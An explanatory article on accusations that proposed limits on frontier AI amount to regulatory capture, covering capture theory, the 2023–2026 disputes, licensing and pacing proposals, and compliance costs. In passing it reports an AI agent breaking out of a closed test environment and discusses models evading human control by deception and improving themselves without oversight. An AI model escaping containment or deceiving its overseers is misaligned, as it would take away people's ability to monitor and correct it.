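# Regulatory capture claims about restricting frontier AI models to a few companies and governments

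## What regulatory capture means and how AI companies came to be accused of it

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics have accused the leading AI companies of this since 2023, because some of those companies, and some researchers and officials, want only a small set of approved firms and a national government to build or use the most capable language models. Supporters of these limits say the models could do grave harm in the wrong hands or escape human control. Critics say the limits would protect the firms already in the lead, and some add that it is dangerous for only a few to hold very capable AI. On 30 November 2026, for example, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture". According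 to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI leaders beg*, Sacks meant rules that are too expensive for start-ups but not for giant companies.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training one takes so much money and computing power that few firms try. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, and run or alter the model on their own hardware. The incumbents, or established firms, are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights of their strongest models private. A rule that makes it hard to publish weights therefore mostly affects their rivals, which is one reason the suspicion of capture arose so quickly.

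### Why an industry might want regulation

The standard explanation of capture comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, while many economists of the time saw regulation as a remedy for market failure that sometimes went wrong. The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

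Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to compel, which no firm has. An industry with political influence could ask the state for money, but a subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing ones then have to share it. Control over entry avoids that problem, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates, while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

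Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year, or about $25 each for some 200 million people. That was too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile, let alone campaigning on it, but the refiners had good reason to do both. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group of producers can organise, while a scattered public mostly cannot. Elections do not correct the imbalance, because voters choose a representative on every issue at once. A politician who turns down industries' requests therefore makes organised enemies and earns very little gratitude from anyone else.

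Stigler's best worked example concerns state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of payload if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Good roads are a public-interest reason to allow heavy trucks, so even in this example private interests were only part of the explanation.

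The rest of the evidence was more mixed. When Stigler tried to predict how early each state licensed barbers, dentists and other occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. His theory also allows small firms to gain more than large ones. The smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Stigler also expected well-organised opponents to delay or block licensing laws. The handful of frontier developers closely resemble Olson's compact group, but the chipmakers, investors and open-weight developers who oppose them are hardly a scattered public.

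### Influence through information

Stigler wrote little about what happens between a firm and an official. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later work that tried to fill this gap, much of which uses a three-tier model of a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, but the legislature relies on the agency to find them out. If the agency learns that the firm could operate more cheaply than it admits, the firm gains from the agency's silence and will offer up to the value of that gain to get it, perhaps as cash but more plausibly as a well-paid job later on. The legislature can respond by rewarding honest reports or by giving the agency less discretion. The review also covers lobbying by supplying information and pressure through threats.

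That last channel does not require favours. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2014 book on regulatory capture, describe two versions. In the political scientist Nolan McCarty's version, the subject is so complex that regulators have to get their knowledge from the industry, and policy leans the industry's way even though the regulators are honestly pursuing the public interest. McCarty adds that this may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. In the legal scholar James Kwak's version, which he calls cultural capture, regulators absorb the industry's worldview until they believe that serving the industry serves the public.

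Both versions fit AI well. The people who know most about what a frontier model can do mostly work for the company that trained it, so a government that wants to set a danger threshold or design a test will end up asking them. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a law-review article against technology-specific statutes, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, for much the same reasons that Stigler and Olson gave. This forecast rests on general theory and would need checking against each actual rule.

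### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*, the economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws closing liquor shops on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists wanted less drinking on the Sabbath, and bootleggers wanted to sell liquor while the legal shops were shut. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers profited from them.

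Nobody in Yandle's story has to lie, because the Baptists believe what they preach. The bootleggers profit from the law however sincere the Baptists are, but that profit has no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. The two groups do want different things from the details of the law. A Baptist, for example, would like the police to chase bootleggers as well. So a clause that adds to somebody's profit without serving the law's stated purpose is better evidence of a bootlegger's influence than the existence of the law is.

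The investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast the heads of AI companies who would gain from regulatory barriers as the bootleggers and the people sincerely worried about AI risk as the Baptists. The analogy is imperfect because a chief executive can fear the technology and also own shares in the company that sells it, which makes the same person both Baptist and bootlegger. Even that executive may find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

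### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that commentators diagnose capture much too easily. They define capture as regulation being repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards an industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". From this they derive a three-part test. Anyone alleging capture should (1) define the public interest in a form that others could show to be mistaken, (2) show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and (3) show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

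Showing that a company would profit from a policy meets none of these conditions. It does not establish what the public interest requires, or that policy has moved away from that interest, since a rule can benefit both the public and a firm. It also does not show that the firm did anything. Carpenter and Moss call industry benefit "deeply insufficient" for a finding of capture, because drift, coincidence and error can all produce it.

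Inferring capture from who benefits can be misleading, as a 1927 decision on American radio shows. The Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which benefited existing stations, and later writers treated the decision as a classic case of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Moss and Carpenter recount that every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, backed the decision because it kept costs down and reception clear. Stigler's example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, is probably the closest any American case has come to proven capture, but Carpenter and Moss still find insufficient proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy.

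This standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases of capture. The airline market was plainly closed, but the industry's role in closing it was hard to trace. AI companies' influence is easier to see, since their chief executives ask for regulation in essays and testimony, but critics mostly can't point to a resulting change in policy. VandeHei and Allen noted in December 2026 that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for slowing the frontier, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. A critic of a proposal can at most allege attempted capture, and has to argue from what the rule would do.

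The definition also covers industry efforts to weaken or remove rules. Moss and Carpenter call this "corrosive capture" and think it is probably much more common today than the pursuit of barriers to entry. An AI company or investor that successfully lobbied against a safety rule the public needed would fit the definition as well as one that lobbied for a needless licence.

### The accusations of 2023

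On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. He asked the senators not to slow down smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, which a threshold based on capability would in principle exempt.

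Congress did not create the agency, and many listeners took the proposal as an incumbent's request for protection from competitors. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, said it meant "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry." They pointed out that OpenAI had taken on profit-seeking investors in 2019, and argued that the capital needed for computing already made entry difficult and that a licence would make it virtually impossible. Their account of motive and likely effect is reasonable, but they say almost nothing about whether the models might be dangerous enough to justify a licence, so they skip the first part of the Carpenter and Moss test.

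AI researchers began to quarrel over claims of regulatory capture in the last days of October 2023, just before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI safety summit. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers, and that licensing was the worst of the proposals.

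Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of massive corporate lobbying and of attempting to capture the regulation of AI. The accusation came in a post on X replying to the physicist Max Tegmark, which accused Tegmark and other worried academics only of giving the lobbyists ammunition. LeCun warned that if the campaign worked, a small number of companies would control AI. Meta had its own interest in the matter, because it had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that July and strict licensing would have threatened that strategy.

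Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. He listed three kinds of risk to prepare for: present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse of the technology by hostile people, and, further off, systems that their makers could not control. His reply addressed the charge of inventing dangers but not LeCun's other point, about who would own the technology once the rules were in place.

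Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google in May 2023. He replied to Ng on X that his departure did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy, because he had left to speak freely about the threat. Ng answered that he had not alleged a conspiracy and did not doubt Hinton's sincerity, but thought that exaggerated fear of extinction was doing harm by encouraging bad regulation. Hinton's departure is good evidence that companies did not simply invent the fear, but Ng could accept this and still hold that they were making use of it.

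The charge later came from the government as well as from researchers. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

### Three claims that often run together

People who say "regulatory capture" about AI may mean that the companies are insincere, that the rules would help those companies, or that the rules are therefore bad, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

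The accusation of insincerity is the weakest. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 percent or more. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Even Sacks has wavered on motive. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, he allowed in March 2026 that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. Still, self-interest can influence which remedies someone proposes in 2026, even if they have sincerely feared the technology since 2013.

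Whether rules would help the incumbents depends on what is in them. Sacks's argument is about fixed costs, which burden a large firm less than a small one. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei answered an earlier accusation of regulatory capture in August 2026 by saying that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Outsiders can check that claim against the text of a bill without knowing Amodei's motives.

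A regulation that helps large companies is not necessarily bad, though people often assume it is without noticing. The economist Sam Peltzman, who defends Stigler's broader insights, does not make this assumption. As the Conversable Economist (2022) summarises his view, requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may do good on balance, even though large drug makers bear the cost far more easily than small innovators, and the 2010 American bank rules aimed to make banks safer but drove many small ones out of the market.

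Distrust of the companies does not have to lead to a call for less regulation. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The accompanying newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), compares the outside monitoring that Amodei favours with bank supervision, which works only because the government can impose serious penalties. On this view, industry-designed rules are too soft.

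Moss and Carpenter use a formula to define when capture ruins a rule. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its ordinary costs, and C the benefits lost or costs added through capture. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η, the minimum that makes it better than the alternative. Capture is "strong", and grounds for scrapping the regulation, only if B − K − C falls below η. Otherwise it is "weak", and the public would gain from reducing C but lose from scrapping the regulation. For a hypothetical rule with B = 10, K = 4 and η = 1, C can be as high as 5 before the public would do better without the rule.

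There are no agreed numbers to put in for frontier AI. Someone who shares Hinton's fears will set B so high that considerable favouritism towards OpenAI or Google seems tolerable. LeCun thought the danger was overblown and that control of AI by a few companies would be a catastrophe, a fear the AI researcher Jeremy Howard also set out in a 2023 essay. Someone who agrees with LeCun will set B near zero and C very high. These two people could agree on every fact about who lobbied for what and still disagree about the licence.

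## The restrictions on offer, from safety duties to a single national project

Critics have described several rules, including the licence that Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, as handing AI to a few companies. The proposals range from a law that would make large developers report on the dangers of their models, while leaving everyone free to train one, to a plan for the United States and its allies to run the only frontier project. Their effect on competition depends on who makes the decisions, what a new developer has to do before it can compete, and whether anyone may still publish model weights. Whether a rule is worth having also depends on the harm it aims to prevent.

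### Duties on large developers

The mildest restrictions put safety duties on large developers, and California and New York already have laws of this kind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sorts the duties that governments were then introducing into four groups. A developer must tell the government before it starts a frontier training run, describe its physical and computer security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and hand over its safety test results.

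The developer still decides what to train and release, but the government learns about these decisions and can punish a company that breaks the rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a tough version in which a supervisory authority could fine a developer, publicise its failings and, in very bad cases, shut it out of the market. One such case would be a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator.

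A new entrant has no duties until it becomes large. Governments have mostly measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and 10<sup>26</sup> operations became the usual threshold. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of that, so a company could have trained a model of that size without crossing the threshold. Governments intend to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few models.

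Officials use compute as a stand-in for danger because they can know it before training starts, while a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues warn that better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model. An efficient newcomer could therefore reach the frontier while staying below the compute threshold. That is good for competition, but it defeats the purpose of the rule if the newcomer's model is dangerous.

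Duties of this sort don't forbid publishing weights, but a large open-weight developer would have to assess the risks first and might then find it awkward to publish a model it had judged dangerous. The concern is severe harm from a model letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control by deception. Anderljung and colleagues stress that such abilities can appear unexpectedly, which is their main reason for requiring tests of every frontier model, including those not yet found to be dangerous.

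### A licence before training or release

Fines come after the damage, so Anderljung and colleagues also consider a licence, which a developer would need before it could release a frontier model widely and perhaps before it could train one. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which makes the paper an obvious place to look for an incumbent's wish list. (A note on its first page warns that being listed does not imply endorsement of every claim, by the person or the employer.)

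The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" presents licensing as one option among several. It supports licensing only for the riskiest AI work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate. According to the paper, licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

A release licence would work roughly like drug approval. The developer shows that it has met a set of safety standards, and the regulator then lets it put the model on the market. The argument for licensing training as well is that a model can do harm before it goes on sale. Someone might steal it, or an employee might leak it. Developers also use models internally long before release and may never release some of them. That last possibility looked remote in 2023, but VandeHei and Allen report that by November 2026 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed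 their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. A release licence would not cover a model that a company kept internal and used to help build its successor.

To get a training licence, a new entrant might have to show that it could protect its model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each run. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to reduce the cost of compliance for small organisations. They also mention in a footnote that the government could license either the activity or the entity, a choice that could greatly affect competition. If the government licenses each model, a newcomer with one good model and a convincing safety case can enter the market. If it licenses companies, those already approved have a strong incentive to keep others from being licensed.

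Licensing would be hard on open-weight developers. Anderljung and colleagues count open release as a form of broad deployment, so publishing a frontier model's weights would require permission. They also want developers to monitor released models and tighten safeguards when new dangers emerge. Developers can do this when a model runs only on their own computers, but they cannot change copies that other people have downloaded.

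Belfield's version would add control over hardware. The duty to notify the government of a training run could become a duty to get approval for it. The developer would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the operator of a nuclear plant must. Only developers that accepted oversight could amass the advanced chips that frontier training needs. Belfield would extend the same condition to countries by barring chip imports to any state whose rules an international AI agency had not certified. A start-up that failed to get approval couldn't get around the rule, because it couldn't buy the chips.

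Anderljung and colleagues explicitly acknowledge the risk of capture. They say that a regulator with too little expertise may come to depend on the industry it oversees, which is the information problem McCarty described. They suggest waiting periods before officials can work for the companies they regulated, staff rotation, independent experts, and a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. They add that even expert regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that its designers should actively work against this. People employed by the likely beneficiaries rarely write this down, so it counts somewhat against the idea that the proposal was a disguised request for protection, though it doesn't show whether the remedies would work.

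### Government review before release

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a much weaker check. Developers may voluntarily let the government examine a finished model for up to 30 days before wider release. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days. The order includes an explicit statement that it creates no licensing requirement.

Legally, then, the developer decides whether to submit the model for review and whether to release it. A new entrant doesn't have to do anything. An open-weight developer may publish without asking, although review before release is most useful for open-weight models because no one can hold them back after publication. The review helps only if the examiners find a dangerous ability before release and the developer acts on the finding.

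The cut from 90 days to 30 would have mattered more under a compulsory scheme. A company with several products could still earn revenue from the others while one model was delayed, but a start-up with a single model would earn nothing from it for 90 days. The order also governs only when a model is released, whereas the 2026 restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos concerned who could use them.

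A voluntary review can become compulsory. Belfield outlines a path in which developers first share their own test results, outside bodies such as government AI safety institutes later run the tests, and regulators finally decide whether to allow release. If the results were poor, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. That last stage would in effect be a release licence. The order's disclaimer rules it out for now, though a later president or Congress could change that.

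### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI*, a newsletter commentary on the essay (Parekh, 2026).

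Some proposed restrictions extend existing duties. A company would have to assess a frontier model when it began training it, when it began using it internally, and when it released it. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, with access like an employee's, and check that its safety practices matched its description of them.

The other elements would give the government power over what companies build. According to a follow-up newsletter, Parekh (2026), also titled *AI*, government agencies or government-licensed private testers would test each model for biological, cyber, national-security and loss-of-control risks. The government could then block a release or an internal training run. For pacing, Amodei suggested two methods in September, limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research and setting capability thresholds. He now prefers the thresholds.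 A model that passed a threshold without matching gains in safety and security could not go ahead. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train" and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

The comparison is fair, though a licence requires a developer to wait for government approval, while a power to block lets it proceed unless the government objects. Compulsory testing narrows this difference, because the developer can hardly release a model before the test results arrive. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. That process would matter a great deal, because an official who could quietly stop one company's training run and allow another's would have enormous influence over the market.

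The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. VandeHei and Allen report a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for itself, during which the model may still do safety and security work. It has also delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a 60-day wait would also be substantial.

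Parekh describes the 60-day wait as covering a "significantly more capable" frontier model, and who it would delay depends on what the model is compared with. If it must be more capable than anything yet built, the wait would delay the leading company but not a follower catching up, so it would shrink an incumbent's lead. If it must only be more capable than the same company's last model, leaders and followers would wait equally. Anthropic's own rule covers models that advance the frontier, which suggests the first reading, the one that would delay the leader most.

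Sacks's objection about fixed costs applies better to the evaluators, audits and repeated assessments. Sacks also said that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. If Parekh is right that the rules reach only companies at or near the frontier, most of those models would fall outside them. This second objection would still apply if the law treated a customised copy of a frontier model as a new frontier model, so the law needs to define "frontier model" carefully.

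Open-weight models would get no special treatment under rules like these. A developer far behind the frontier could keep publishing its weights, but if it caught up, it would have to show that its safeguards matched its model's abilities. Users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so an agency that took this seriously would probably block some open releases that it would allow if the weights were kept private. Incumbents would benefit, even though the rule has a clear safety purpose.

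Two of Amodei's positions fit badly with a bid for protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from being sued for harm caused by their carelessness. An industry that wants a comfortable regulator usually asks instead for a single national rule that overrides state law and a shield from liability. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points, but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

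In the essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The plan is meant to prevent misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control over the models.

### Shared limits on capability

Hours later Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published a proposal that is harder to classify, because it would limit how capable the models are without limiting the number of developers. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

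Besides misuse, Altman and Brockman worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what its makers want, if it were far beyond human understanding. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what the models do.

As a common measure they suggest perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each successive word, or piece of a word, and perplexity summarises how surprised it was by the ones that actually came:

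perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub> )

Here N is the number of pieces and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would score 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and Parekh notes that Amodei has credited the company for the idea. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is fairly objective, but it depends on the text testers choose and doesn't directly measure whether a model can deceive people or design a pathogen. One of the competitors proposed it, so any body that adopted it would want to check how it treats other developers' models.

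Almost everything else is still open. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Parekh adds that they name no role for government, unlike Amodei, who wants Congress to act. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. Downes concludes that the idea is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh on the idea, since a limit that rises only after a company has shown that its safeguards work is still a limit, but it is about right as a description of what anyone had agreed to by December 2026.

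Unlike an ordinary barrier to entry, a ceiling on capability holds back the leaders and leaves newcomers free to catch up. But newcomers could not overtake the leaders, so a challenger that matched OpenAI's model would have to win over OpenAI's existing customers on price or service. OpenAI is at least explicit about its commitment to competition. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

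They want shared rules so that a cautious company does not fall behind a reckless one. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and that the company says the pause set it back against its competitors. A limit on capability in principle treats open and private weights alike, but a test based on monitoring would be much harder for an open-weight developer to pass, because the developer can't see what a downloaded copy is doing.

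### A single national or allied project

The best-known version of the idea of a government project is in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. The essay was partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, probably through a partnership with the leading laboratories and cloud companies. His reasons were that start-ups could not protect the technology from Chinese spies and that it would decide military power. In December 2026 no such project existed. OpenAI and Anthropic were still separate companies, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public.

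Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, proposes an allied version. The United States and its allies would partner with companies to train frontier models at facilities with extensive security. The project would begin with a pilot and grow as the results justified more investment. It would later "fold in remaining projects" and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield compares it with the two alternatives thought likely if costs keep rising, a giant project run by Big Tech or one run by a single state, and argues that an allied project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than either.

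Once the remaining projects had been merged into the joint project, the partners would decide what to train. A new entrant might be able to join the project but could not compete with it. Frontier weights would presumably stay private, because publishing them would defeat the aim of preventing theft. The project is also meant to prevent misuse and a dangerous race between states. Belfield expects institutions on this scale to take years or decades to set up.

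Andreessen has made the most serious accusation that officials wanted such an outcome. In podcast interviews in late 2024, he described meetings he and his business partner Ben Horowitz had with Biden administration officials that spring. He said the officials told them not to fund AI start-ups, because AI would be left to two or three large companies working closely with the government, which would protect them from competition and control them in return. Ben Buchanan, the former White House special adviser on AI, later disputed that this was the administration's view.

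Andreessen and Buchanan are both recalling private conversations, so the administration's published policy is easier to check. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and share their safety test results, but it did not create a licence or cap the number of firms. It also told agencies to promote competition in AI. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being and recommended monitoring them. These documents show that a market of two or three companies was not the stated policy, but they do not disprove Andreessen's account, since an official may say in a meeting what the government would never publish. Even if his memory is exact, he describes officials choosing a market structure. To call that regulatory capture under the Carpenter and Moss test, someone would also have to show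 that the favoured companies had brought it about.

### Which proposals limit the number of companies

Only a national or allied project and the policy that Andreessen says he heard described would reduce the number of frontier developers by design. The duties, the licence, the June order, Amodei's law and the shared limits set conditions that any developer could in principle meet, without listing approved firms or fixing their number. "Restriction to a few companies" therefore doesn't accurately describe most of the proposals, although it may turn out to be their effect. A company licence or a rule about who may buy chips could leave only a few approved firms if the regulator were slow or favoured those it had already approved.

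Cost may also limit the number of developers to a few, even without legal restrictions. Belfield estimated that training a frontier model in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, which no start-up, university or open-source group could raise, and that regulators would be dealing with five to ten companies worldwide. If so, a licence would exclude few developers that could otherwise compete. But the estimate assumes that progress continues to depend on ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case. Small developers could then afford to reach the frontier, and a badly designed licence might stop them.

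| Proposal | Who decides | What a new entrant must do | Open-weight models | Main harm it targets | Names or caps firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on large developers | Developer, with penalties for breaches | Nothing until it is large | Allowed after risk assessment | Undetected dangerous abilities | No |
| Licence to train or release | Regulator | Prove safety and security first | Frontier weights need permission | Large-scale misuse, theft, loss of control | No, but a licence for companies could become a list |
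| Order of 2 June 2026 | Developer; review is voluntary | Nothing | Allowed | Dangerous abilities found too late | No |
| Amodei's Part 2 | Government agency, which can block | Nothing until near the frontier, then tests, evaluators and a wait | Agency could block frontier releases | Misuse, self-improving AI, loss of control | No |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Not specified | Stay under the limit or prove safeguards | No separate rule; monitoring is harder | AI beyond human control | No |
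| Allied project | Governments and partner companies | Join the project | Frontier weights probably private | Theft, misuse, a race between states | Yes, once it absorbs the other projects |

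## Compliance costs and small developers

The most common version of the capture charge, which Sacks made against Amodei's plan, is about fixed costs. A company with ten thousand customers may need nearly as many lawyers and testers to comply with a safety rule as a company with ten million. The strength of the argument depends on how much compliance costs and who has to pay for it.

### How a fixed cost favours large firms

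A fixed compliance cost takes a smaller share of a firm's revenue as the firm grows. If a hypothetical rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.01 percent of it. A start-up with $20 million would pay 25 percent, which is probably more than its whole profit margin.

The same cost can stop a firm from starting at all. Investors will back an entrant only if its expected profit, π, exceeds F plus all the other costs of entry, E:

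π > E + F

A fixed compliance cost deters only firms that expect to earn enough to cover development but not enough to cover compliance as well. If a product costs $1 million to build, an extra $5 million in compliance costs will stop many projects. If it costs $1 billion, the same $5 million deters only projects expected to earn between $1 billion and $1.005 billion, and nobody can forecast an AI company's profits to within half a percent.

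Legislators can also exempt small firms. Suppose the invented rule applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue:

| Yearly revenue | Burden if everyone pays | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Under the exemption, the start-up pays nothing. The smallest firm not exempted bears the heaviest burden, 1 percent, which is a hundred times the giant's share. So the exemption moves the disadvantage from start-ups to mid-sized challengers, which may be the competitors an incumbent worries about most.

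A threshold can also make firms limit their growth. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) found that French companies bunched just below 50 employees, where a set of labour regulations begins. An AI company that doubles its sales every year is unlikely to turn customers away to save 1 percent of revenue, but one whose sales have stalled at $490 million might.

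### Why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. In the paper, a dominant firm competes with a fringe of smaller firms. When the smaller firms' costs go up, they sell less or leave the market, and the market price rises. The dominant firm profits if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own cost per unit. Unlike a firm that sells below cost to drive out competitors, it doesn't have to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

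An incumbent can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also closes smaller competitors. Suppose a rule costs the incumbent $5 million and closes a start-up with $20 million in revenue, half of whose customers move to the incumbent. The incumbent gains $10 million in sales. If it keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar, it gains $6 million and is $1 million better off after paying for compliance. If the rule closes ten such start-ups, the incumbent is $55 million better off.

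The economist Oliver Williamson analysed a real dispute of this kind in 1968. Large, mechanised American coal companies were accused of agreeing with the miners' union on high wages across the industry. The large companies paid these wages too, but small mines suffered more because they used more labour per ton of coal.

A fixed compliance cost is less effective against competitors than a higher wage. A higher wage adds to the cost of every ton, so small mines cut production at once. A yearly fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it raises prices only if some competitors close or never open. With the $500 million exemption, the start-up stays in business and the incumbent loses $5 million. Anyone who makes this argument about an AI law therefore has to identify the rivals that would pay.

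### Whom the California and New York laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has two tiers. The lower tier covers a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The upper tier covers a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The findings at the start of the law include a wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

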